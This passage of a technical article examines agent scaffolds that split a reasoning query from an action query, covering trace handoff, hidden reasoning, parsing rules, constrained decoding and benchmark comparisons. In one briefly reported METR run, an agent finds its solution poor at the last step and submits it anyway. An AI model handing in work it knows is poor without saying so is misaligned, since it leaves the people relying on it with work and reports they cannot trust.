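I(s) = 0.3 D(s) + 0.2 K(s) + 0.25 L(s) + 0.25 C(s)

D counts inference steps, K measures how many specialist terms the segment contains, L measures its links to other segments, and C measures how close it is to the final answer. The researchers set the weights by hand. The program then spreads importance along the links between segments, much as Google's original PageRank did with links between web pages. It picks the best segments that fit the token budget, writes short sentences to fill the gaps, and checks that the result still supports the conclusion.

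Average accuracy was 0.52 with 64 tokens of selected text and 0.37 with the first 64 tokens of the trace. The paper reports this difference of 15 percentage points as a 40.5% relative improvement. The advantage was still substantial at 128 and 256 tokens, but it shrank as the token limit grew because a longer prefix contains more of the important text. Most accuracy curves flattened at around 512 tokens.

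The comparison favors the method. At 64 tokens, the program keeps the conclusion and the main evidence for it, while a prefix of that length usually ends long before any conclusion. Much of the gain could come from letting the answerer read the answer. Bi and colleagues didn't test the simplest baseline, the last 64 tokens of the trace. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it would have been a strong baseline, since Jev gained far more from the end of a trace than from its first tenth.

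The program also uses a third model in the handoff, Qwen3-32B, which is as large as the biggest thinker, to compress the trace. If the shortened trace lacks evidence for its conclusion, the program either restores more segments or writes a brief statement to fill the gap. The answerer could therefore read a justification that the thinker never gave. A scaffold that compresses traces this way needs to log the compressed version as well, because that is the text the actor saw.

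Traces worked better when thinker and answerer came from the same model family. Bi and colleagues suggest that related models write and read reasoning in more compatible forms. Across families, DeepSeek-R1 traces helped Qwen3 answerers more than Qwen3 traces helped DeepSeek-R1 answerers. This difference may have little to do with the traces, since Qwen3 answerers knew more medicine and could do well even with a poor trace. On the Japanese questions, where guessing gives 20%, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 23.2% with its own reasoning, and Qwen3-8B scored more than 40 points higher.

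Using a large model to reason and a medium-sized model to answer kept much of the accuracy of using two large models. This arrangement would be attractive for an agent because a cheaper model could issue the commands after the expensive one had done the reasoning.

Both studies used exam questions and puzzles, however, so extending their results to agents is an inference. A turn in a game may have several good moves, whereas the questions in these studies have one fixed answer that the trace either contains or doesn't. A thinker can also reach the right decision without writing the exact command. Agents get feedback too, so a closed actor that copies a wrong conclusion will see "Nothing happens" and get another turn, unlike in an exam. But a small copying mistake at one turn changes the situation that the thinker faces at the next. The contrast between the closed and open modes is probably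 the most transferable finding, since it follows from how little a model can work out when it has to answer immediately.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

All the models in these experiments have open weights, so the researchers could read the full reasoning, cut it anywhere and place it in another model's thinking block. The largest American providers don't allow this with their current models.

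According to Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A developer can request a summary written by a different model, but by default the newest models return a thinking block with an empty text field. Each block also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer can send this copy back unchanged in the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning, offers summaries on request and returns encrypted items that developers can include in later requests. Google's *Thought signatures* describes equivalent encrypted strings for Gemini. Function calls to Gemini 3 models fail if the developer doesn't return these strings.

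Some Chinese developers do expose the reasoning text. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows it in a separate field from the answer, and a scaffold can copy it into any prompt.

When the thinker is a closed model, a builder can pass on either a readable summary of its reasoning or the unreadable original. The summary can go to any model. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but neither of the two studies above tested summaries written by a provider, and a summary that drops a "maybe" or an object's name could change the action. An evaluator can't check what the summary left out but can see how long the full reasoning was, because Anthropic and OpenAI both count and bill for the hidden tokens. A compute-matched comparison is therefore still possible.

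The encrypted original contains the full reasoning, but only certain models can use it. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can read the blocks of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, while the only other model that can read Fable 5.2's blocks is Mythos 5.2. OpenAI removes the reasoning when a developer switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family, partly to prevent distillation, which means training another model on the output. A larger actor can therefore receive a small thinker's full reasoning, but in the cheaper arrangement that CoT-X favors, with a strong thinker and a smaller actor, the actor receives only a summary.

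A builder might want Fable 5.2 to think and Haiku 5.5 to act. Haiku 5.5 is a good candidate for a closed actor because the builder can turn off its thinking at all but the two highest effort levels. But it can't read Fable 5.2's encrypted blocks, so the builder has to request summaries and paste them into the action query as ordinary text.

Using one model for both queries avoids that problem but creates another. The action query needs a new instruction, and a builder might put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. With the newest Claude models, changing the system prompt, the list of tools or an earlier message invalidates every thinking block after the change, and the request can fail with an error. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API drops the affected reasoning and still processes the request. An agent could then choose its actions without the reasoning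 trace in its context while the scaffold appeared to work normally. To detect this, an evaluator would have to check the response field that reports such removals. Adding the new instruction at the end of the conversation avoids the problem with both providers.

A builder could also ignore native reasoning and ask for the trace in the reply, as in the mug game. Anthropic warns that several of its current models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse requests that try to draw out their internal reasoning this way. Asking for a plan is presumably less likely to trigger a refusal than telling the model to write down all its thoughts. Even then, a model whose native thinking is always on may reason privately before it writes the trace. In that case, the actor would read a text written after the model had already decided, and the log would hold no readable record of the earlier reasoning.

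A builder also cannot present a trace as a current Claude model's own thinking, which the force-answer and free-generation modes require. Claude models since version 4.6 reject requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply, and text that a developer writes into an empty thinking block has no effect. The trace has to go into the prompt as ordinary text, where the model may treat it as someone else's suggestion. *Reasoning that Travels* does not establish whether a model uses a trace in the prompt the same way it uses one in its own thinking. Experiments that swap one trace for another would test this directly.

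### What stays in the context between turns

Each turn produces a reasoning trace, which the scaffold can either include in later queries or leave out. Cui and colleagues discarded their traces, which somewhat reduced consistency. The Chinese company MiniMax has published scores for an agent both with and without its earlier reasoning.

MiniMax trained its M2 model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the model's technical report, defines what it calls reasoning state persistence. If Hₜ is the conversation history at turn t, rₜ the reasoning, aₜ the action and oₜ the tool's output, the history normally grows like this:

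Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ assistant(rₜ, aₜ) ⊕ tool(oₜ)

The symbol ⊕ means that the program appends the item. When the scaffold drops the reasoning, the history grows by less:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ assistant(aₜ) ⊕ tool(oₜ)

The technical report mentions consistent gains from keeping the reasoning and gives no figures. MiniMax (2025) had published some in a post shortly after the model's release:

| Benchmark | Task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference (points) |
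| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | +23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | Search and research | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |

The gains vary a great deal. The technical report lists software engineering among the areas with especially large improvements, but in these figures it has the smallest gain, possibly because a coding agent's work survives in the files it has edited, and the agent can reread them to see how far it had got. In a customer-service conversation, a plan or a half-finished check of the company's rules may exist only in the reasoning.

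The post doesn't give the number of runs or any margin of error, so the difference on SWE-bench Verified could be noise. The larger differences are less likely to be noise, but they apply to a model whose training data included the interleaved reasoning. Dropping that reasoning gives the model a kind of history it rarely or never saw in training. A model that had learnt to work without its earlier reasoning might lose less performance.

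Keeping everything also fills the context. When MiniMax tested the later M2.7 on BrowseComp and two other search benchmarks, its scaffold deleted all earlier replies and tool outputs once they exceeded 30% of the maximum context, so that the search could continue. M2.7 still scored 77.8 on BrowseComp, far above the original M2, so a strong agent can evidently recover from occasionally losing this history.

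MiniMax published its figures because many developers were dropping the reasoning by accident. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which many other companies copied, had no way to send reasoning back, and many applications that used Anthropic's interface also left it out. The same model could therefore score 87 or 64 on τ²-bench depending on whether the scaffold returned its reasoning, which a published result might not mention. Some providers now require developers to send the reasoning back. Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* says that requests without the earlier reasoning will fail if the conversation includes tool calls, and DeepSeek has a similar requirement.

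Defaults have moved the same way. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it. Anthropic's current models keep all of it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Opus and Sonnet models keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress. Unlike this article, Anthropic defines a turn as lasting until the model finishes its reply to the user, so one turn can include dozens of tool calls.

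As a result, how a scaffold delivers observations can determine how much of its earlier reasoning an older model receives. If a game's output arrives as the result of a tool call, the whole game may be one turn in Anthropic's sense, and all the reasoning stays in context. If the output arrives as a new user message, as it does in TALES, each move starts a new turn and the server removes the earlier reasoning. Two evaluators could run the same Claude model on the same game and unintentionally give it quite different amounts of its past reasoning. A two-stage scaffold that stores its traces as ordinary text avoids this, because the server treats them like any other part of the conversation and the evaluator can choose which traces to include in each query.

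## The second query: turning the trace into a valid action

The scaffold must turn the actor's reply into a command the environment can execute. It specifies the reply's format, may restrict which words the actor can use, parses the reply and checks the resulting command. If the command is invalid, a rule determines what happens next. Evaluators who set up these steps differently can get very different scores from the same model.

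### From a reply to a command

In the mug game, the action query ended with "Reply with one short command." The actor might return "put plate on table". It might also return "I'll put the plate on the table now", which contains the right decision in a form the game doesn't accept, or "drop plate", which looks like a command but uses a verb the game doesn't support.

A scaffold can prevent many of these errors by listing the legal actions in the query, as *Among Them* does, so that the actor only has to choose one. But the list can also reveal rules that the agent would otherwise have to discover. An ALFWorld player has to learn the one-object rule from failed commands, whereas a list of legal commands would hint at it by leaving out "take mug" while the agent held the plate. Scores with and without a list therefore measure somewhat different abilities.

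If the actor answers with an option's number, the answer needs almost no parsing. But if the actor mistakenly writes 4 instead of 3, the game executes a different legal move, whereas a misspelt command usually fails and leaves a sign of the error in the log.

Free text leaves more work to the parser. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, scored answers to the GSM8K arithmetic problems in two ways. In the first, a program searched for the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a number. In the second, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, read each answer and extracted the number. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% with the phrase search and 75.5% with Haiku. Llama 3 8B scored 46.9% and 55.7%. Changing the parser reversed the ranking of the two models.

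A model that parses text makes mistakes too. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rescored Llama's recorded answers to a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. The score was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Haiku as the parser, and 61% with a few looser patterns that Kurt wrote by hand. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "e-S-S-E".

### When the command is invalid

Suppose an actor returns an invalid action on 2% of turns, independently of other turns. The chance that a 50-turn episode has no invalid actions is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The effect on the score depends on the scaffold's rule for handling invalid actions.

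| Rule | Effect over 50 turns |
| --- | --- |
| Forfeit | Only 36% of episodes reach the end |
| Retry once | 98% of episodes avoid two invalid replies on the same turn |
| Default move | The agent loses one turn per episode on average |
| Nearest match | The scaffold executes the legal command most similar to the reply |

An agent that would otherwise win every episode on its last turn scores 36% if an invalid action ends the game, and 98% if the scaffold allows one retry first. A default move such as "look" does little harm in a household game with time to spare, but a random legal move in chess could lose the game.

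Real errors are rarely independent. An actor that gets an object's name wrong will probably get it wrong again on the next turn. If it fails on 20% of turns in one game out of ten and never in the others, the overall rate is still 2%, but 90% of games contain no invalid action. Retries also help less when errors cluster. At temperature 0, repeating the same query normally produces the same reply, so the scaffold has to add an error message or raise the temperature. The error message may help the agent by telling it something about the game. Each retry uses tokens that a compute-matched comparison should count. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, which promotes a competing method, says a retry may never succeed.

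Matching the actor's output to the nearest legal command can execute an action that the actor didn't choose. Suppose the actor returns "drop plate" and the legal commands include "heat plate" and "put plate on table". A rule that counts character changes picks "heat plate", which is four changes away, because "put plate on table", the intended action, is more than ten away. The log then shows a strange but valid action, and an evaluator could easily blame the model for it.

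### Forbidding invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output while the model is writing. The developer describes the allowed outputs in a grammar, a set of formal rules. Before the model writes each token, a program rules out every token that could not lead to an allowed output and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Forced closure also rules out tokens, leaving only the closing marker.

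This guarantees that a finished output is valid. It can also change which valid action the actor chooses, because the program removes individual tokens rather than whole commands.

Suppose the mug is in a closed cupboard and the only legal commands are "take fork" and "open cupboard". In this invented example, each word is one token, and the actor begins with "take" 60% of the time and "open" 40% of the time. After "take", it writes "mug" 99% of the time and "fork" 1% of the time.

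| Command | Legal | No constraint | Retry until legal | Constrained decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| take mug | No | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| take fork | Yes | 0.6% | 1.5% | 60% |
| open cupboard | Yes | 40% | 98.5% | 40% |

The grammar allows "take" because "take fork" is legal. Once the actor has written "take", the grammar allows only "fork" next. The actor therefore takes the fork more often than not, even though it gave that action very little probability to begin with. When invalid actions are retried instead, the same model nearly always opens the cupboard.

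One remedy is to score each legal command as a whole, much as the decision model Jev scores a list of options. Another is to put the legal commands in the prompt as well as in the grammar, so that they are in the actor's context before it generates the first word. Kurt likewise recommends checking that the prompt shows the exact structure the grammar will enforce.

### Strict parsing in LEAP

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these rules. To speed up a larger agent, it trains small models to predict the agent's next action. The method executes an action only if the large model also generates it, so a program has to parse both actions strictly to decide whether they are identical.

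On TaskBench, which tests planning with everyday services, a reply had to contain exactly one call to an existing tool. The argument names had to match the tool's definition exactly, and every value had to be text. On OpenAGI, another planning benchmark, the agent named a tool between two tags. If a reply contained several tagged names, the parser took the last one, because a reply may mention other tools before the chosen one. On both benchmarks, the model had up to 512 tokens for its reasoning and a separate limit for the action of 32 tokens on OpenAGI and 128 on TaskBench.

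Gemma-4-31B, one of the two large models, often used the wrong syntax, such as wrapping calls in code blocks or using the tool-call markup it had learnt in training. Xu and colleagues used a program to rewrite such replies into the required form before parsing, and counted every rewrite. In one TaskBench run, the program rewrote 33 of 949 actions, or 3.5%. A typical task took five actions, so without the rewrites about 16% of tasks would have contained a rejected reply, assuming independent errors.

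For customer-support tasks from τ²-bench, a grammar restricted the large model to one call to one of 44 tools. The model could still fail to return an action, because the reasoning and the action shared a budget of 2,048 tokens. In one run, six tasks passed through an identical context. The model returned a valid action in four of them, but in the other two it used up the budget without returning one, and the task ended.

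Valid output is also weak evidence of a good decision. On TaskBench, an untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model produced parseable output 64% of the time, but it chose the same action as the large model only 25% of the time. After training on the large model's actions, without seeing its reasoning, it chose the same action 75% of the time.

Reasoning did affect the large model's choices. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B choose again in situations where it had already chosen an action after reasoning. On τ²-bench, it picked the same action 42.5% of the time with reasoning off and 65.0% with reasoning on. On TaskBench, the figures were 84.8% and 96.9%.

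### Whether strict formats impair reasoning

Many builders separate the queries because they think reasoning and strict formatting interfere with each other in a single reply. A model that must produce valid JSON may reason less, state its answer before its reasoning, or make mistakes because it also has to track the syntax.

Tam and colleagues tested this on small models from 2024. They compared free text with three ways of getting structured output: JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON; a prompt that specified the format; and a two-step method in which the model answered in free text and then converted its answer. The structured replies had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and the researchers varied the wording of the prompts.

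On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.6% with free text to 49.3% with a prompt that specified JSON fields. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.2%. The two-step method did about as well as free text for most models, although Llama 3 8B lost a little accuracy because of conversion errors.

These losses have different causes. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every reply to the last-letter puzzle. It scored 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. That result shows how much answering before reasoning can lower accuracy, a problem developers can avoid by enforcing the order of the fields.

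On GSM8K, 60% of Haiku's JSON replies failed to parse, enough to explain most of its 63-point drop. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main reason for the gap between formats, but this fits GPT-3.5, which had almost none on GSM8K, better than it fits Haiku. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Haiku scored 87.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 74.7%, both close to their free-text results, so JSON syntax alone did little to lower their scores.

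In November 2024, .txt, which develops the constrained decoding library Outlines, published a rebuttal by Will Kurt, who works there. Kurt found that the structured and free-text conditions used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt contained the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt with a worked example, put the reasoning field first, and reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B.

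| Task | Free output | Constrained output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concludes that constrained output improves performance, but the evidence is thin. The four-point gain on last letters amounts to six of the 150 puzzles, and all the results come from one small model. The test does show that a model can keep its accuracy under a grammar if the prompt explains the format and the reasoning comes first. However, the reasoning field in the last-letter test held at most 250 characters, so the result may not extend to problems that need long reasoning.

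A later test by Tam and colleagues also found smaller effects. GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K with an enforced set of fields, compared with 94.6% in free text. On the last-letters task, it scored higher with the fields (86.1%) than in free text (83.1%).

Format restrictions sometimes helped a great deal when the task was to choose from a list. On a medical test with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. An action query with a list of legal moves resembles this test more than the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, which is a good reason to constrain its output even if the reasoning query's output is left unconstrained.

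The dispute matters less for models with native reasoning, because a single call already separates their thinking from the formatted reply.

### Tests on tool calls

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, compared ordinary function calling with a plain-text alternative. They prompt the model to think about which tools are relevant, then write the name of every available tool followed by YES or NO. A short program finds the YES lines and runs those tools, and another model call writes the response to the user. This design separates choosing an action from answering the user, but the model still thinks and chooses in the same reply.

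The test used 32 invented messages, half to a music venue's customer service and half to a mental-health assistant. Ten models handled each message five times under two versions of the prompts, for 6,400 trials in all. A reply counted as correct only if it selected exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with function calling and 87.5% with the plain-text method.

| Model | Function calling | Plain text |
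| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 72% |

Every model improved, but Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout accounted for almost half of the total gain. The 18-point gain can't be credited to the removal of JSON alone, because the plain-text prompt also asked for explicit thinking, made the model consider every tool in turn, and cut the input by nearly half. Going through every tool makes it harder to forget one, and seven of the 16 messages in each setting required several tools. Johnson and colleagues tested only single messages and tools without arguments, so an agent that has to fill in an account number or a file path might gain less.

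Training can fix the format without a second query. In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a very small model (270 million parameters) to turn Arabic requests into function calls. Before training, 87% of its outputs on the test set failed to parse. Afterwards fewer than 1% did, and most of the remaining errors were valid calls with the wrong content. An evaluator who reports only task success can't distinguish outputs that fail to parse from valid calls with the wrong content.

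### Aider's architect and editor

Code is harder to fit into an action format than a choice of tool, because it may be hundreds of lines long. In JSON, the model also has to escape every quotation mark and line break in the code with a backslash. Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool Aider, compared models' performance when they returned code in Markdown and in JSON (reported in Willison (2024), *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*). Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5% of the exercises with Markdown and 54.1% with JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 fell from 60.6% to 51.1%, while one version of GPT-4o barely changed.

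A strict format can also help. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* reports that a rigid format for listing changed lines worked much better than looser formats or function calling. Apparently because programs normally read this format, the model wrote out code that it had previously replaced with comments about what to add.

In September 2024, Gauthier split the work between two queries. An "architect" model describes how to solve the problem in any form it likes. An "editor" model receives that description and writes the file edits in a format that Aider can apply. Gauthier's post on the design gave these pass rates on Aider's benchmark of 133 Python exercises:

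| Model | Alone | With an editor | Editor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 79.7% | 85.0% | DeepSeek or o1-mini |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4% | 80.5% | Itself |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 75.2% | Itself |

The self-paired results are more informative because no second model contributed any ability. PromptLayer's *Aider architect mode* attributes this gain to splitting the task into planning and editing. But the gains were only four exercises for Sonnet and five for GPT-4o, and the extra query also gave each model more tokens to work with. In both 85% pairs, the editor wrote out whole files instead of only the changed parts, so the edit format also differed from that of o1-preview's single-model run.

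Aider then moved to a harder benchmark. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes 225 exercises in six programming languages, where the model gets a second attempt after seeing the failed tests. The benchmark reports how often a model follows the edit format separately from how many exercises it solves. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 as architect with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor solved 64.0%. On Aider's leaderboard, R1 alone had solved 56.9% and Sonnet alone 51.6%.

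The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon beat the pair on its own, scoring 64.9% with up to 32,000 thinking tokens. According to Willison (2025), that run cost $36.83 and the pair's cost $13.29, so by then the split was mainly a way to save money. Single models have since scored much higher. AI Stats' *aider polyglot* lists GPT-5 at 88% in August 2025 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro at 80% in February 2026, both without a separate editor. A model therefore no longer needs the split to do well on this benchmark, though an editor might still add a few points.

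## How the split changes scores in interactive tasks

Aider's small gains from pairing a model with itself could have come from the extra tokens instead of the split. Most results from agents with separate planning and acting steps have a similar problem. Developers who add a query to separate the steps usually also change the prompt, the tools, the token budget or the number of candidate actions, and any of these can change the score.

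### What a fair test needs

A fair test would run five versions of an agent on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same rule for invalid actions.

| Version | Queries per turn | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action only | 1 | The baseline without reasoning |
| Reasoning and action in one reply | 1 | Whether reasoning helps |
| Thinking query and action query, same model | 2 | Whether the split helps |
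| Same thinker, different actor | 2 | How much depends on the actor |
| One reply with extra room for reasoning | 1 | Whether more tokens would have done as well |

Comparing the second and third versions isolates the effect of the split. Many published comparisons leave out the second version and test a two-query agent against one that acts directly, so their results mix the benefit of reasoning with the benefit of separating it from the choice of action.

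The test needs a lot of tasks. If two equally good versions each attempt 100 tasks once, the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points, so a 5-point gain on a benchmark of that size could easily be luck.

### What a second query costs

Suppose the context at some turn is 8,000 tokens long, the trace takes 2,000 tokens and the action takes 50. With a single query, the agent reads 8,000 tokens and writes 2,050. With two queries, the thinker reads 8,000 tokens and writes 2,000, and then the actor reads the context and the trace, 10,000 tokens in total, and writes 50. Both designs write the same amount, but the two-query agent reads 18,000 tokens instead of 8,000. Over 50 turns of this size, it reads 500,000 more tokens.

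Caching makes much of this cheap. If the action query begins with exactly the same text as the thinking query and goes to the same model, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of those 8,000 tokens and often charges less for them. *Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists July 2026 prices for three models. The table applies those prices to the example. It assumes the provider charges full price for the context in the first query, then the cached price for the same context and full price for the trace in the second.

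| Model | 1,000 turns, one query | 1,000 turns, two queries | Increase | Reasoning tokens the difference would buy, per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $1.69 | $2.00 | 18% | 1,080 |
| MiniMax-M3 | $4.86 | $5.94 | 22% | 900 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $6.60 | $9.85 | 49% | 1,667 |

Splitting costs the most with Qwen3.6-Plus because its listed price is the same for cached and new tokens. In a long game, the provider will also have already cached most of the first query's context. For the two models that discount cached tokens, this lowers the bill both with and without the split, but makes the percentage increase from splitting larger.

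The choice of actor and handoff also affects the cost. A different actor model can't use the thinker's cache, so it reads all 10,000 tokens at full price. An actor that sees only the trace reads 2,000 tokens, so the whole turn costs little more than a single query.

These figures show that "compute-matched" is ambiguous, because two designs with the same number of output tokens can differ in input tokens, cost and running time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a control matched on cost would let the single query reason for about 3,080 tokens instead of 2,000. An evaluator has to state which quantity the control matches.

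### One plan for the whole task

Jason Starace, an independent researcher, ran a controlled comparison that covers part of this design. For Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the question was how far the scaffold alone can move a model's score. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, which call for web searches, code and reading files. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models, with three attempts at each of 139 questions, in three scaffolds:

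- ReAct, in which the model reasons and acts in one loop.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without access to tools, and a fresh prompt then gives the same model the plan and the tools.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews the progress and can ask for revisions.

The planner-then-executor scaffold separates thinking from acting only once per task. The executor then runs its own loop for as many steps as it needs. Native reasoning was off for every model.

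The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two question levels, where it did worst with ReAct. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on these questions with planner-then-executor than with ReAct, and Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate and cheapest combination of all. The choice of scaffold made little difference for GPT-5.5, with gaps of 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

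The 28-point figure excludes attempts that crashed because of a software bug. The bug mostly affected the two scaffolds with a planner, and about a fifth of Opus's attempts at the harder questions with those scaffolds did not finish. When Starace counted crashed attempts as failures, the gap was 14 points. Neither figure is clearly right, because counting crashes as failures penalizes the planners for a bug, while excluding them inflates the planners' scores if the bug was more common on long and difficult attempts.

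The small gaps are weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. Each gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so chance variation would nearly always produce one even if the three scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 to 6 points may be due entirely to chance.

The bigger problem for judging the effect of the split is that the agents had different tools. The ReAct agents had a web browser that they operated step by step, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and lists the difference as a deviation from the plan. An agent with a planner may therefore have scored higher because searching was easier than browsing. The results contradicted the prediction that writing a plan first would help most on questions that involve files, where the order of operations matters.

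### Advice before every action

Triframe, a scaffold from the nonprofit METR, splits each turn into stages. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), an advisor query first works out a strategy. Several actor queries then propose actions in parallel, several rater queries compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes the highest-rated one.

The advisor and one actor would make up a two-stage protocol, but Triframe also samples several actions and picks among them, which can raise a score even if the advice is useless. Suppose an actor proposes a good move 60% of the time. Three independent proposals include at least one good move 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a perfect rater would always pick one. Real raters are imperfect and real proposals tend to repeat each other, but a gain from Triframe still can't be credited to the advisor without testing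 a version that has no raters.

METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes METR's tests of that model in 2024. In a basic agent loop, o1-preview wrote good plans and suggestions but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. When it advised other agents instead, the combination performed about as well as the best public model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A split should help this kind of model most, since it reasoned better than it acted. But other agents did the acting, in a scaffold that METR had optimized, so the test changed the actor as well as the number of queries.

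More elaborate scaffolds do not reliably score higher. METR compared the time horizons of agents in its own scaffolds and in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5% of them.

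METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate. An explicit plan can also keep an agent on a bad approach. In one run, Opus made a four-step plan in Claude Code, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Extra reasoning while the agent waits

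Sun and colleagues propose Second Thought, a method that adds thinking queries without delaying the agent. In an ordinary agent loop, the model does no reasoning while it writes out a command and the environment runs it. Second Thought runs four more queries during that interval. As soon as the main reasoning for a turn ends, the scaffold sends them to the same model, each with the full history and the new reasoning trace. The model uses one query each to look for unchecked assumptions in the trace, recall constraints from earlier in the task, prepare next steps for likely outcomes, and suggest different approaches.

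These queries produce notes of at most 25 words. When the environment responds, the scaffold stops the queries, discards any unfinished note and appends up to five notes from each query to the observation. The notes arrive too late to affect the current action, but the model reads them on the next turn. The model still writes both its reasoning and its action in reply to the main query, so the experiment tests additional thinking queries without splitting the original reply.

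Sun and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. The success rate on a single attempt did not change significantly in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, both on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (a set of 89 command-line tasks), it rose significantly, by 12.4 percentage points with Qwen3.6-Plus and 10.2 with MiniMax-M3.

The study also controls for extra reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking before it had used as many tokens as Second Thought's parallel queries would have, the program blocked the closing marker and made it continue. Some scaffolds do the reverse, forcing closure to keep reasoning short. The control was possible in four of the nine combinations.

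| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary agent | Longer main reasoning | Second Thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.7% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Qwen3.6-Plus | 52.0% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.3% | 46.1% | 51.7% |

Second Thought beat the control all four times, but only by two to five tasks. In the one combination here with a significant gain, longer reasoning alone produced 6.8 of the 12.4 points, which without the control would also have looked like an effect of the parallel notes.

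On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software, DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated about 54,500 tokens per task in the longer-reasoning control and about 33,900 with Second Thought, counting the parallel queries. The control still solved four fewer of the 150 tasks. But Second Thought processed much more input, because each extra query includes the whole history again. Compared with the ordinary agent, it raised the cost per task by 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 152% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 182% for MiniMax-M3, almost entirely because of this repeated input. Keeping only one of the four queries reduced the increase to between 16% and 36%.

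Two variations tell us more about separate thinking queries than the main result does. In one, the agent waited for the parallel queries to finish instead of cutting them off, which makes them an ordinary extra thinking stage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then solved 56.7% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at most 48,400 tokens of sequential writing. The control solved 49.3%, or 11 fewer tasks, with more sequential writing. This suggests that several queries with specific instructions can help more than a longer trace. The improvement may come from the instructions, though, since the control wasn't told to check its assumptions or recall the task's constraints.

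In the other variation, the parallel queries received the history without the latest trace. They produced more notes, but the success rate fell from 52.0% to 49.3%, about the level of the ordinary agent. The difference is small, only four tasks, but it is in the direction one would expect if an extra query needs to include the current plan to produce useful notes about it.

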